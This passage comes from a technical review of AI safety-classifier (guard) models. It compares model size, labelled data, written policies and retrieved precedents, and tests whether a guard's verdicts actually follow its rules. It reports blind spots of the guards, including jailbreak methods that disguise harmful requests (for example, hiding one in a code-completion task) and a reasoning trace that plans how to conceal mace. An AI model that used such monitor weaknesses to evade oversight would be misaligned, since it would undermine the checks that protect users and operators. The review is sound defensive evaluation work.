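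| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 50.3% | 56.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 50.0% | 61.8% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22M | 49.9% | 59.6% | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| TextCNN | 4M | 45.1% | 50.2% | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| Word-frequency model | n/a | 52.9% | 53.3% | 25.2% | 1 ms |

The students lost 3 to 10 points on standard prompts. On adversarial prompts, which are written to disguise the harm, DistilBERT did about as well as the teacher. Qwen's time is for a compressed version that scored 46.7% on standard prompts.

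The F1 scores make the smallest models look better than they are because both sets of prompts used to calculate them contain only harmful texts. The word-frequency model, which uses only fragments of text and their frequencies, came close to the teacher on standard prompts but flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which were chosen because they resemble violations. Certain words may indicate what kind of harm a text is about but not whether the text is harmful.

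The researchers also report the share of harmful prompts that three of the models flagged under any category. The teacher caught 73.6%, Qwen 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%, so each missed about a quarter. Combined with the false positive rates, these figures give a d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless texts, of about 2.3 for both the teacher and Qwen and 2.0 for DistilBERT. By this measure, Qwen did as well as the teacher with a sixteenth of the parameters, and DistilBERT caught more than the teacher only because it flagged texts more readily.

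Rare harms are a problem for this method. Only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts concerned self-harm, so a student model could miss all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. The researchers therefore weighted examples of rare categories more heavily, by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12. For self-harm in the full collection, the weight is about 8.6. When they trained the 4-million-parameter TextCNN without the weights, its F1 on self-harm fell from 57% to 20%. However, weighting can't supply forms of self-harm that are missing from the training examples.

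Student models also learn the teacher's mistakes. Llama Guard often missed personal data, so the researchers added the personal data label to all 1,711 texts from a dataset made up of such data. They could correct this error because they knew what the dataset contained, but less obvious errors would have stayed in the labels.

All the models, from the smallest network to the teacher, detected only about 14% of the harmful advice in the full test. The researchers blame the category itself, which overlaps with both ordinary advice and crime. Labelling in advance still requires a clear policy, since a vague category produces labels that no student can learn from.

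### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues compared the two ways of conveying a policy more directly, although they put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. In the instruction version, the models received Bluesky's label descriptions, the reasons behind its policy and detailed rules. In the example version, they received the label descriptions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each of nine labels, and ten safe posts. These results are for 1,000 random posts:

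| Model | Precision, instructions → examples | Recall, instructions → examples | F1, instructions → examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.42 |

Examples worked about as well as instructions for Gemini and GPT, and slightly worse for Gemma. Several other open models, including the Qwen models, did clearly worse with examples. However, only about 25 of the random posts were unsafe, so Gemma's rise in recall from 0.67 to 0.92 is a difference of about six posts.

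The examples also made the prompts much longer, especially because many included images. Gemma handled about 49 posts a minute with the full written policy and about 10 with the examples. Training on the examples would avoid this slowdown, but the study did not test that. The study also provides little evidence about small models, since the open general models all had at least 24 billion parameters.

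Its results for ready-made guards are more relevant to small classifiers. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general Llama 4 model it is based on scored 0.44. Training on labels from one policy seems to have made the model worse at applying another. But Shieldstral, a policy-conditioned guard, scored only 0.13. It flagged 34% of the random posts, perhaps partly because the researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post.

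### Looking up past decisions

A classifier can also use labelled examples without learning them in training. It can store them in a library and look up the closest ones each time it judges a text. *Case as Judge* (2026), by Lu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, describes a system of this kind called CaseLaw. It works as follows:

1. A language model called NoteCap extracts the riskiest passages from a post and summarises its main claim, topic and style.
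2. An 8-billion-parameter model turns the result into a vector, and the system finds the 16 stored cases with the most similar vectors.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the post. The required similarity varies from case to case, and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

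Moderators change the policy by relabelling the stored cases. NoteCap needed 100,000 annotated posts for training, but those annotations describe what a post contains rather than whether it is allowed, so they remain valid under a new policy.

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The library held 40,000 cases. The researchers then added exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of one person that does not generalise to all men or all women, which changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The table gives average precision and recall over the four levels.

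| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 35B model with the written policy | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on labels | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for this view because they use the same base model. Training on labels raised precision and recall by about 27 points. The fine-tuned model was also trained with policy information, but the prompted model had the policy too, so the labels probably account for most of the gain.

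This approach has a drawback when the policy changes. Under the revised policy, the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12 points, while CaseLaw lost less than two. But CaseLaw had the new labels, and the paper does not report retraining the fine-tuned model on them, which might have recovered much of the loss. Even after the drop, the fine-tuned model remained about 19 points ahead of the one that relied on the written policy.

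CaseLaw therefore avoids retraining but still requires relabelling. If the changes were spread evenly, moderators would have to correct about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases. They can use keyword and similarity searches to find the cases a new rule affects, but someone has to judge them.

CaseLaw also needs a large and varied library. Its average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%, because common labels received more votes simply by having more cases. Rare harms are therefore as much of a problem for CaseLaw as for a trained classifier. One advantage is that a reviewer can see the cases that decided a verdict and read the reasons moderators recorded for them.

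Similar examples do not always help a model that has to interpret them itself. In the Bluesky study, choosing the examples closest to each post roughly doubled the average false positive rate, from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7%. This is probably because the prompt always included ten similar violations for each label, while the safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. So a harmless but rude joke would appear beside many rude violations and few, if any, harmless jokes.

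Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used a text version of the same Bluesky posts but retrieved the five closest posts as examples regardless of label, so the examples could include similar but harmless posts. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. The examples raised Jev's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.936 and Laya's from 0.521 to 0.661.

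They also tested precedents together with written rules. On Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules, Jev chose the exact rule, or correctly chose none, in 29.4% of cases with the rules alone and 51.6% when it also had five precedents. In six Reddit communities, adding precedents raised Jev's score from 52.7% to 65.1% but lowered Laya's from 38.1% to 36.7%. Adding precedents to written rules can evidently improve results a lot, but only if the model is able to use them.

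### When labels are worth their cost

Labelling saves the most money when the policy is stable and there are many messages to check, because the operator pays for the labels once and saves on every message. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates the cost of one fixed-category task, unrelated to safety, at $7 to $11 per million texts for small trained classifiers and $463 to $2,702 for prompted large models. If labelling 10,000 texts cost 20 cents each, or $2,000, the operator would recover that cost after about 4.4 million texts at the smallest saving in those ranges, $452 per million. An operator that relabels everything each month would need that much traffic every month to break even. The saving over a small policy-conditioned guard would be much smaller, since even Shieldstral needed only twice as much computing as Iris.

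A written policy has the advantage when a harm is new, the rules change often or labels are scarce. OpenAI recommends its policy-reading models for these situations, and when an explanation matters more than speed. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that taking the time to train a dedicated classifier may give better results on more complex risks. A library like CaseLaw's suits an operator that changes its rules often but already has tens of thousands of past decisions. With only a few hundred cases of a new harm, such a library would probably do no better than a trained classifier.

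Operators can also combine labels and written rules. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a compact trained classifier that takes the names and descriptions of its categories as input, and reports accuracy competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its policy-reading model will assess. This saves computing, but the policy-reading model never receives the violations they miss. If the first classifier catches 77% of violations, as DistilBERT did, the whole system can catch at most 77%.

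## How much size and tuning data matter after safety training

In experiments from 2021 to 2024, larger models were much better at applying rules, but few of the models had been trained for the task. People who think applying rules takes a large model expect much of that advantage to remain after safety training, while those who think small models can learn the skill expect most of it to disappear. The fairest test compares classifiers of different sizes from the same model family that had the same training. Developers have now released several such families. Size makes almost no difference in some, while in others the larger classifier leads by as much as 25 points.

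### The two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes by training its general gpt-oss models to apply a supplied policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and is marked right only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them. The table also gives F1 on two easier sets, one of which (ToxicChat) consists of messages people sent to a chatbot.

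| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (untuned) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (untuned) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

On the multi-policy test, training raised the smaller model's score by 11.5 points and the larger model's by 13.8, which widened the larger model's lead from 0.4 points to 2.7. Training therefore mattered far more than size on this test. On the other two test sets, the trained models scored the same or nearly the same.

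The multi-policy scores look low because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model judges each policy correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it judges all k policies correctly with probability pᵏ. OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied. If it supplied ten, a score of 43.6% would mean that the model judged 92.0% of individual policies correctly, and 46.3% would mean 92.6%. The untuned 20B model would have judged 89.3% correctly.

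The models' names also exaggerate their difference in size. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion, a ratio of 5.6, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion for each token, a ratio of 1.4. The unused parameters still matter, because different tokens use different ones and the larger model can store more knowledge in total. Still, comparing these two models tests the effect of size much less strongly than comparing models of 20 and 120 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. It also doesn't show how models with 1 or 2 billion parameters would perform.

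Even the smaller model is too slow for some uses. OpenAI lists the time and computing power it needs as one of its two main limitations, and says this makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI sometimes runs its own internal version in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the verdict is "unsafe".

### Easy prompts and hard reasoning traces

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers the smaller sizes. Its developers tuned all three versions of this fixed-taxonomy guard on the same 1.19 million labelled samples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives these average F1 scores:

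| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| English responses | 82.0% | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| Chinese responses | 84.9% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 74.8% | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Responses in 17 languages | 74.2% | 78.1% | 77.6% |

The smallest model has a thirteenth of the largest model's parameters but scores only 1.9 points lower in English. Most of the benefit of size comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, except on multilingual prompts, where the 8-billion-parameter model is still clearly ahead.

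Where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn can matter more than model size. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. On ToxicChat, switching the smallest model from strict to loose mode raised its F1 from 65.1% to 77.7%. Using the largest model instead, also in loose mode, added only another 5 points. The averages in the table use whichever mode scored better on each test, but an operator without labelled examples would not know which to pick.

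Larger models have a bigger advantage on harder material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on four models' reasoning traces and final answers to them. In one example, a user asks how to get mace past airport security. The model's reasoning describes ways to hide the mace, but its final answer is a refusal, so a guard should label the reasoning unsafe and the answer safe. The table compares the F1 scores of the smallest and largest guard in each family.

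| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4% → 73.1% | 52.9% → 63.1% | 51.0% → 66.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4% → 60.5% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 50.4% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5% → 88.4% | 71.8% → 75.7% | 81.5% → 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5% → 91.2% | 65.9% → 82.6% | 68.7% → 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 76.6% → 84.3% | 81.7% → 86.1% |

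Wu and colleagues conclude that larger guards within a family do consistently better, and every row is consistent with that. But the size of the gain depends on the type of text being classified. The two versions of YuFeng-XGuard, another guard from Alibaba, tie on prompts, with the small one slightly ahead on the English prompts alone. The large version leads by almost 8 points on reasoning traces. The purpose of a short prompt is usually clear, whereas a reasoning trace may run for pages and mix a harmful plan with objections to it.

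The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. About 46% of the reasoning traces were unsafe, so a guard that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 63%. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor ShieldGemma clearly beats that at either size, and the larger versions could score higher partly because they flag more texts. The labels also came mostly from a vote among three large models, which might favour guards that judge as large models do.

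More parameters do not always help on hard cases either. In *PSRT*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of the reasoning guard GuardReasoner. On four ordinary safety benchmarks, F1 averaged 80.5% for the 1-billion-parameter version, 82.7% for 3 billion and 82.6% for 8 billion. They also used five jailbreak methods to disguise harmful requests. From smallest to largest, the models caught 46%, 74% and 56% of these. On one method, which hides the request in a code-completion task, the figures were 3%, 86% and 50%. These large differences suggest that each model happened to learn different cues in training, and that a guard's size poorly predicts how well it will handle an unfamiliar jailbreak.

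### Training that size could not replace

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from size. They began with the three Qwen3Guard models, which can judge a prompt or a response but often fail when the same harm appears in another format. For example, a plan to leak protected data might appear as a user's request, a command in the log of an AI agent using software tools, or a message between agents.

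The researchers took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and presented each in up to five formats, which gave them 8,482 training samples. Besides the usual training on labels, they trained the guard to represent different versions of one case in similar ways. For a sample i and another version p of the same case with the same label, the model tries to reduce

−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

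Each z is the model's internal summary of a sample, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the samples that i is compared with, including p. The constant τ, here 0.07, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when i is closer to p than to unrelated cases. Another term penalizes the guard for being more confident about one version of a case than its accuracy on the other versions justifies.

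The table gives F1 on three tests in formats the training did not cover. ATBench contains agent logs, PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if such logs break a supplied policy, and DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues built for DynaGuard, is a test of custom rules.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before this training | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
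| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| UniGuard 4B | 67.1% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| UniGuard 8B | 66.8% | 65.8% | 75.0% |

The training raised the smallest model's average by 45 points. Starting from a model 13 times the size added another half a point.

This does not mean that 0.6 billion parameters are enough for these tasks. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained specifically to find policy violations in agents' logs, scored 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench, so all three UniGuard models had a lot of room to improve. UniGuard's main training data contained no policies. When Pham and colleagues added examples with policies from the benchmark's own training set, the smallest model rose from 64.8% to 70.3%, a bigger gain than any from increasing model size. The larger models probably could have learned to check policies better if their training had included such examples.

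F1 may also hide differences between model sizes. If about half the cases in ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 67%. Two guards with scores in the mid-60s could therefore differ substantially in how well they separate violations from acceptable cases.

### A separate model for each rule

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) found that the effect of size depends on the rule. Their method trains one small model per rule, using only a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. A larger model lists the ways cases can vary, then writes borderline cases with a label for each. One copy of the model defends the label while two others act as judges, and the case goes into the training set only if both judges agree with the label within two rounds. If they don't, the larger model uses their objections to revise the case. Each rule gets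 1,000 training examples.

The researchers tested four rules. One tells a chatbot to give a set reply if a user repeats a message three times, and another forbids it from revealing the GPS location of individual employees. The other two concern whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions and whether a text gives health advice. The table shows accuracy on human-curated test cases.

| Rule | Test cases | Untuned Qwen2.5 14B | Trained 3B | Trained 14B |
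|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 158 | 48% | 92% | 93% |
| Privacy | 112 | 53% | 80% | 85% |
| Plan checking | 164 | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Health advice | 200 | 60% | 79% | 85% |

Mazza and Levi trained models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the repetition rule levelled off at a small size, but accuracy on privacy and health advice kept rising with model size. These gains are uncertain because the test sets are small. The 5-point gain on privacy amounts to about six cases, and the 6-point gain on health advice to twelve. On separate test cases written by a language model, the 14-billion-parameter model led by only 2 points on privacy and 3 on health.

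Repetition, which Mazza and Levi call a simpler task, is simpler only after training. The untuned 14-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on it, and DynaGuard-8B, which has to interpret whatever rule it receives, was wrong on more than half of the cases that involved counting. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one counting rule does not need to learn to interpret counting rules in general. Health advice is harder to recognise from a pattern, because a sentence about how vaccines work may or may not be a recommendation.

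The quality of the training examples mattered more than size or rule. In another experiment, accuracy on the human-curated cases fell from 85% to 58% when the researchers skipped the debate and trained on the first drafts. This 27-point drop is much larger than any difference between sizes in the table.

### How many tuning examples a guard needs

The clearest evidence on the amount of tuning data comes from Sreedhar and colleagues' experiments with reasoning guards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on random samples of different sizes from one public safety dataset, with a reasoning trace for each example. For every size up to 5,000 examples, they repeated the training on four different samples. The untuned model's F1 on their benchmarks was 77.4%.

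| Training examples | Average F1, standard safety |
|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6% |
| 1,000 | 78.0% |
| 2,500 | 82.8% |
| 5,000 | 84.0% |
| Full dataset (about 87,000) | 84.1% |

Performance levelled off at about 5,000 examples, and 2,500 were enough to come within 1.3 points of the score with the full dataset. With only 500, the model did worse than with no training.

That last result probably reflects the length of training more than the amount of data. Each model went through its examples five times, so the one with 500 examples made a tenth as many adjustments as the one with 5,000. When the researchers trained a model on 500 examples for 50 passes, to match the number of adjustments, F1 rose to 82.8%, only about 1 point below the model trained on 5,000.

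Reasoning traces may explain why so few examples were enough. A yes-or-no label gives a model at most one bit of information, whereas these traces averaged about 300 tokens and explained why the text was harmful or harmless. But the study does not show how scores change with the amount of training data for guards that learn from labels alone. One such guard scored 83.2% with the full dataset and might also have come close to that with 5,000 examples.

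The curve also covers only one model, which had 8 billion parameters, already followed instructions and scored 77.4% before this training. The training therefore adjusted an ability the model largely had. A model of 1 billion parameters might need more examples because it starts further behind, or it might level off just as early at a lower score. Sreedhar and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but they did not repeat the one that produced this curve.

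Small datasets look less adequate when users disguise their requests. Zhao and colleagues trained four reasoning guards, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, on 8,000 examples. They caught about 97% of openly harmful prompts, but 56% to 73% of those disguised with three jailbreak methods. GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained on more data and then trained further on difficult examples, caught 96% of the disguised prompts. Its training differed in more than the amount of data, so the variety of the examples could matter as much as their number.

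Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with much larger datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3Guard was tuned on 1.19 million samples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.80 million. They scored almost the same on prompts (88.4% and 88.3%), but on reasoning traces Qwen3Guard scored 75.7% and YuFeng-XGuard 84.3%. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard tuned on about 87,000 samples, scored nearly as high as both on prompts (86.4%) but only 59.6% on reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues treat the link with the amount of data as suggestive, because the guards also differ in data quality and training methods. WildGuard also started from a different, older model.

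A classifier trained on a moderate amount of good data can also beat a model that only reads the policy. The other limitation OpenAI gives for gpt-oss-safeguard is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform it. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models are far larger than the classifiers operators usually train this way.

### One set of categories or any policy

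Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 54.1 million samples, which is surprisingly many if 5,000 examples are enough. The number is so large partly because each sample pairs a text with a question, so one text can appear many times. For example, pairing 741,000 texts with 73 questions each would produce about 54.1 million samples.

The models also had to learn different things. A guard with fixed categories has to learn one boundary between safe and unsafe content, and a few thousand examples may be enough for that. If a guard has to apply any policy it is given, it must learn how the boundary moves when the policy's wording changes, and even a large number of examples judged under the same policy teaches it little about this.

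The experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues support the same conclusion. On custom policies, a guard trained on 5,000 examples had an F1 of 87.1%, and one trained on the full dataset had 87.8%, a gain smaller than the usual variation between runs. The researchers then added 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot had varied instructions about which topics to discuss, and some of the user's messages strayed from them. This raised F1 from 87.1% to 89.3%, a larger gain than that from some 80,000 additional examples of ordinary safety data in the full dataset.

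Size may matter more for this skill as well. The table compares the Llama and Gemma models before and after training on the ordinary safety data with reasoning traces:

| Model | F1, standard safety | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.5% → 83.0% | 80.9% → 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4% → 84.1% | 78.8% → 87.8% |

After training, the smaller model was only 1 point behind the larger one on standard safety but more than 4 points behind on custom policies, where it had started ahead. The two models come from different companies, so the gap may not be due to size. DynaGuard provides some evidence that size matters, because within its single model family, the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained far less than the larger ones in the length of policy it could handle.

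It is unclear how much of Shieldstral's data was necessary. Its makers compared training stages and found that adding generated examples, about 8% of the total, greatly improved its performance on narrow categories, which again suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. DynaGuard learned to apply unfamiliar rules from 80,000 examples, though with many errors. A more informative experiment would keep the number of texts fixed and vary the number of policies, then do the reverse, at several model sizes.

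### Languages with little training data

Languages give another way to test the effects of size and data, because a guard sees far more text in some than in others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts in many languages. These are F1 scores in strict mode:

| Language | Share of tuning data | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | Gain, 0.6B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
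| English | 21.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 85.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 5.4 |
| French | 3.0% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 3.5 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 9.1 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 75.7% | 84.8% | 88.4% | 12.7 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 7.1 |
| 30 others (average) | Not given | 72.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 11.7 |

The developers produced most of their multilingual data by translating existing samples into 15 languages, so many of the 30 others probably had no safety examples. The smallest guard is 18 points worse on these languages than on English, and the largest is 8 points worse. The gap between the two guards is about six times as large in these languages as in English.

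A shortage of safety examples cannot fully explain why the smallest model does worse in some languages than in others. Korean had more than three times as much tuning data as French, and Arabic had more than 1.5 times as much, yet the model was at least 10 points worse in both than in French. It may have learned French better in pretraining, or French may be easier for it because the language has so much in common with English. The Qwen Team attributes the results in languages with little tuning data to the underlying models' multilingual pretraining. A larger model can retain more from pretraining text in a rare language, which would explain why size helps most there, but the team did not test this by varying the pretraining.

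OpenAI's results on a translated general-knowledge exam fit this explanation. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored higher than the 20B version by 3 points in Spanish, 8 in Yoruba and 9 in Swahili. The exam tests question answering, not classification, so these scores show only that the smaller model has learned less, or can express less of what it has learned, in those languages.

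Tuning in the right languages can still outweigh size. The Qwen Team ran other guards of fewer than 10 billion parameters on the same prompts:

| Guard | English | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 95.4% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
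| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8% | 50.9% | 51.6% |

WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard V2, both tuned on English data, have the highest scores in English and the lowest in Arabic. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats both by about 35 points on the 30 other languages, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The underlying models also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. PolyGuard, tuned on data in 17 languages, also does well. Llama Guard 3 scores about the same in every language, which suggests that its difficulty is with RTP-LX's definition of toxicity rather than with the languages.

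Size helps less in classifying chatbots' responses than in classifying prompts. On a response test in 17 languages, the largest Qwen3Guard beat the smallest by 2.7 points in English and by an average of 4.2 points in the eight languages that the team did not list separately. The 4-billion-parameter version was slightly better than both. The response test covers fewer languages than the prompt test, and a response usually gives a guard more text than a prompt does.

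Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between sizes in one language, because the texts may not be equally difficult. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, including several trained mainly on English. The Chinese prompts may have been easier to judge, since they were sampled separately from the English ones, although Wu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that guards handle Chinese better. An average over 30 languages can also hide a language in which a guard hardly works. And since RTP-LX tests for toxicity using the guards' own categories, it does not show whether a small guard could apply an unfamiliar policy to a text in Swahili, or follow a policy written in Swahili.

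## Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A classifier can achieve high accuracy without using the rule in its prompt, because texts that break a safety rule usually look harmful anyway. A classifier that only recognises harm in general misjudges harmful-looking texts that the policy allows and innocent-looking texts that it forbids, but many test sets contain few of either.

Sadhu and colleagues found that a word-frequency model did well on several benchmarks without the policy as input, including DynaGuard's own test, DynaBench. When they fitted the model on some of the test conversations and scored it on the rest, it reached an AUROC of 0.982, so the conversations that broke their policies must have differed in wording from those that did not. When they fitted the same model on DynaBench's training set, it did little better than chance on the test set. DynaGuard learned from that training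 set, so its scores probably don't come from these differences in wording, although it may have learned other cues.

Careful labelling does not remove such shortcuts. Human experts labelled the documents in the AIReg-Bench benchmark, yet word frequencies in the documents alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.957. In another benchmark, SafePyramid, the conversations alone gave an AUROC of 0.500, exactly chance, but the text of the rule alone gave more than 0.90. A model could do well on SafePyramid by learning which rules usually go with a violation, without using the conversations.

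### Three ways to change the policy

To find out whether a verdict depends on the rule, researchers keep the text the same and change the policy. There are three common ways to do this:

- Remove the rule that the text violates and keep the others. The right verdict changes to "safe".
- Reorder the rules. The right verdict stays the same.
- Replace the violated rule with its opposite, a rule on the same subject that permits the conduct. The right verdict changes to "safe".

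A classifier that ignores the policy will pass the reordering test. The test can only detect a classifier that uses the rules but gives too much weight to their position.

Testing a classifier by removing a rule can make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a policy forbids medical advice, and a classifier flags any text about medicine whenever the policy mentions medicine. The classifier will correctly change its verdict when the rule is removed. But it will still wrongly flag the text if the new rule is "The chatbot may give medical advice", so replacing the rule reveals the mistake.

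A guard that labels almost everything safe will also score well on removal and replacement, since "safe" is the right answer after the change. The results therefore mean little unless we know how many violations the guard caught before the change.

### Removing the violated rule

*LPG* reports a test in which the researchers removed the violated rule. Qwen3-4B then changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, its reasoning version in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B in 36%. The researchers concluded that DynaGuard's special training had eroded an ability the general model still had.

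When they also removed the whole policy, all three models almost entirely stopped flagging conversations, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B therefore responds to the policy, but only crudely. It needs some rules in its prompt before it will flag a conversation, but it often keeps flagging one when only irrelevant rules remain.

Qwen3-4B's 64% needs checking because it is hard to explain as a share of all 267 DynaBench violations. The model caught only 35 of them before the removal, so it had already called about 87% safe. If the figure counts every violation that the model called safe after the removal, it should be about 87% or more. If it counts only the verdicts that changed, it could be at most 13%.

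The 64% is probably a share of the violations that the model had flagged with the full policy, in which case violations it always labeled safe don't inflate the figure. But the figure would then rest on about 35 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 47% and 78%. A model that rarely flags violations may also return to "safe" after any small change to its prompt. Removing an irrelevant rule would show how often this happens, but the test did not include this.

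A fairer comparison counts the violations that a model flagged under the full policy and called safe after the rule was removed. The estimates in the table combine the three percentages with each model's results on DynaBench. The number of violations that DynaGuard-8B caught comes from *AdaGuard*.

| Model | Violations caught, out of 267 | Share of these that changed to "safe" | Right both times |
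|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 64% | about 22 (8%) |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 101 | 82% | about 83 (31%) |
| DynaGuard-8B | 184 | 36% | about 66 (25%) |

By this count, DynaGuard-8B did about three times as well as the ordinary Qwen3-4B, so the test is only weak evidence that training on rules makes a model worse at reading them. The estimates assume the percentages are shares of the violations caught and that the removal test used similar cases. Even so, DynaGuard-8B has a serious problem, since it would have kept flagging about 118 conversations that no longer broke any rule. The reasoning model did best, but even it handled fewer than a third of the violations correctly both times.

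The researchers ran the reordering test on a different benchmark, GuardSet-X. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, so it was not ignoring the list of rules entirely. Average accuracy can hide instability. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1% after the reordering, although about a third of its verdicts were inconsistent across the orderings. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 80% to 89%.

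### How LPG works

The same researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, built LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail), a 4-billion-parameter guard model based on Qwen3-4B, to get the benefit of reasoning without the delay. Its full reasoning would have three stages: working out what the user wants, finding the relevant rules, and giving a verdict with the number of any violated rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

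LPG writes only the verdict. For the first two stages, it takes ten "latent" steps, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. At each step, the model's final internal state becomes the next input, where a word would normally go. During training, the researchers pushed LPG's internal state just before the verdict towards the state that a model reaches after writing out all of the reasoning. Leaving out this part of the training lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points.

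The researchers also tried to stop LPG from relying on a rule's position in the list. They paired each of about 40,000 training examples with a new, shuffled list of rules, and sometimes mixed in rules from other sources. But whenever a text was labelled "unsafe", its list included the rule it violated. LPG therefore never saw an unsafe text become acceptable because that rule had been removed, so it could still learn to recognise bad texts first and then look for a rule to cite.

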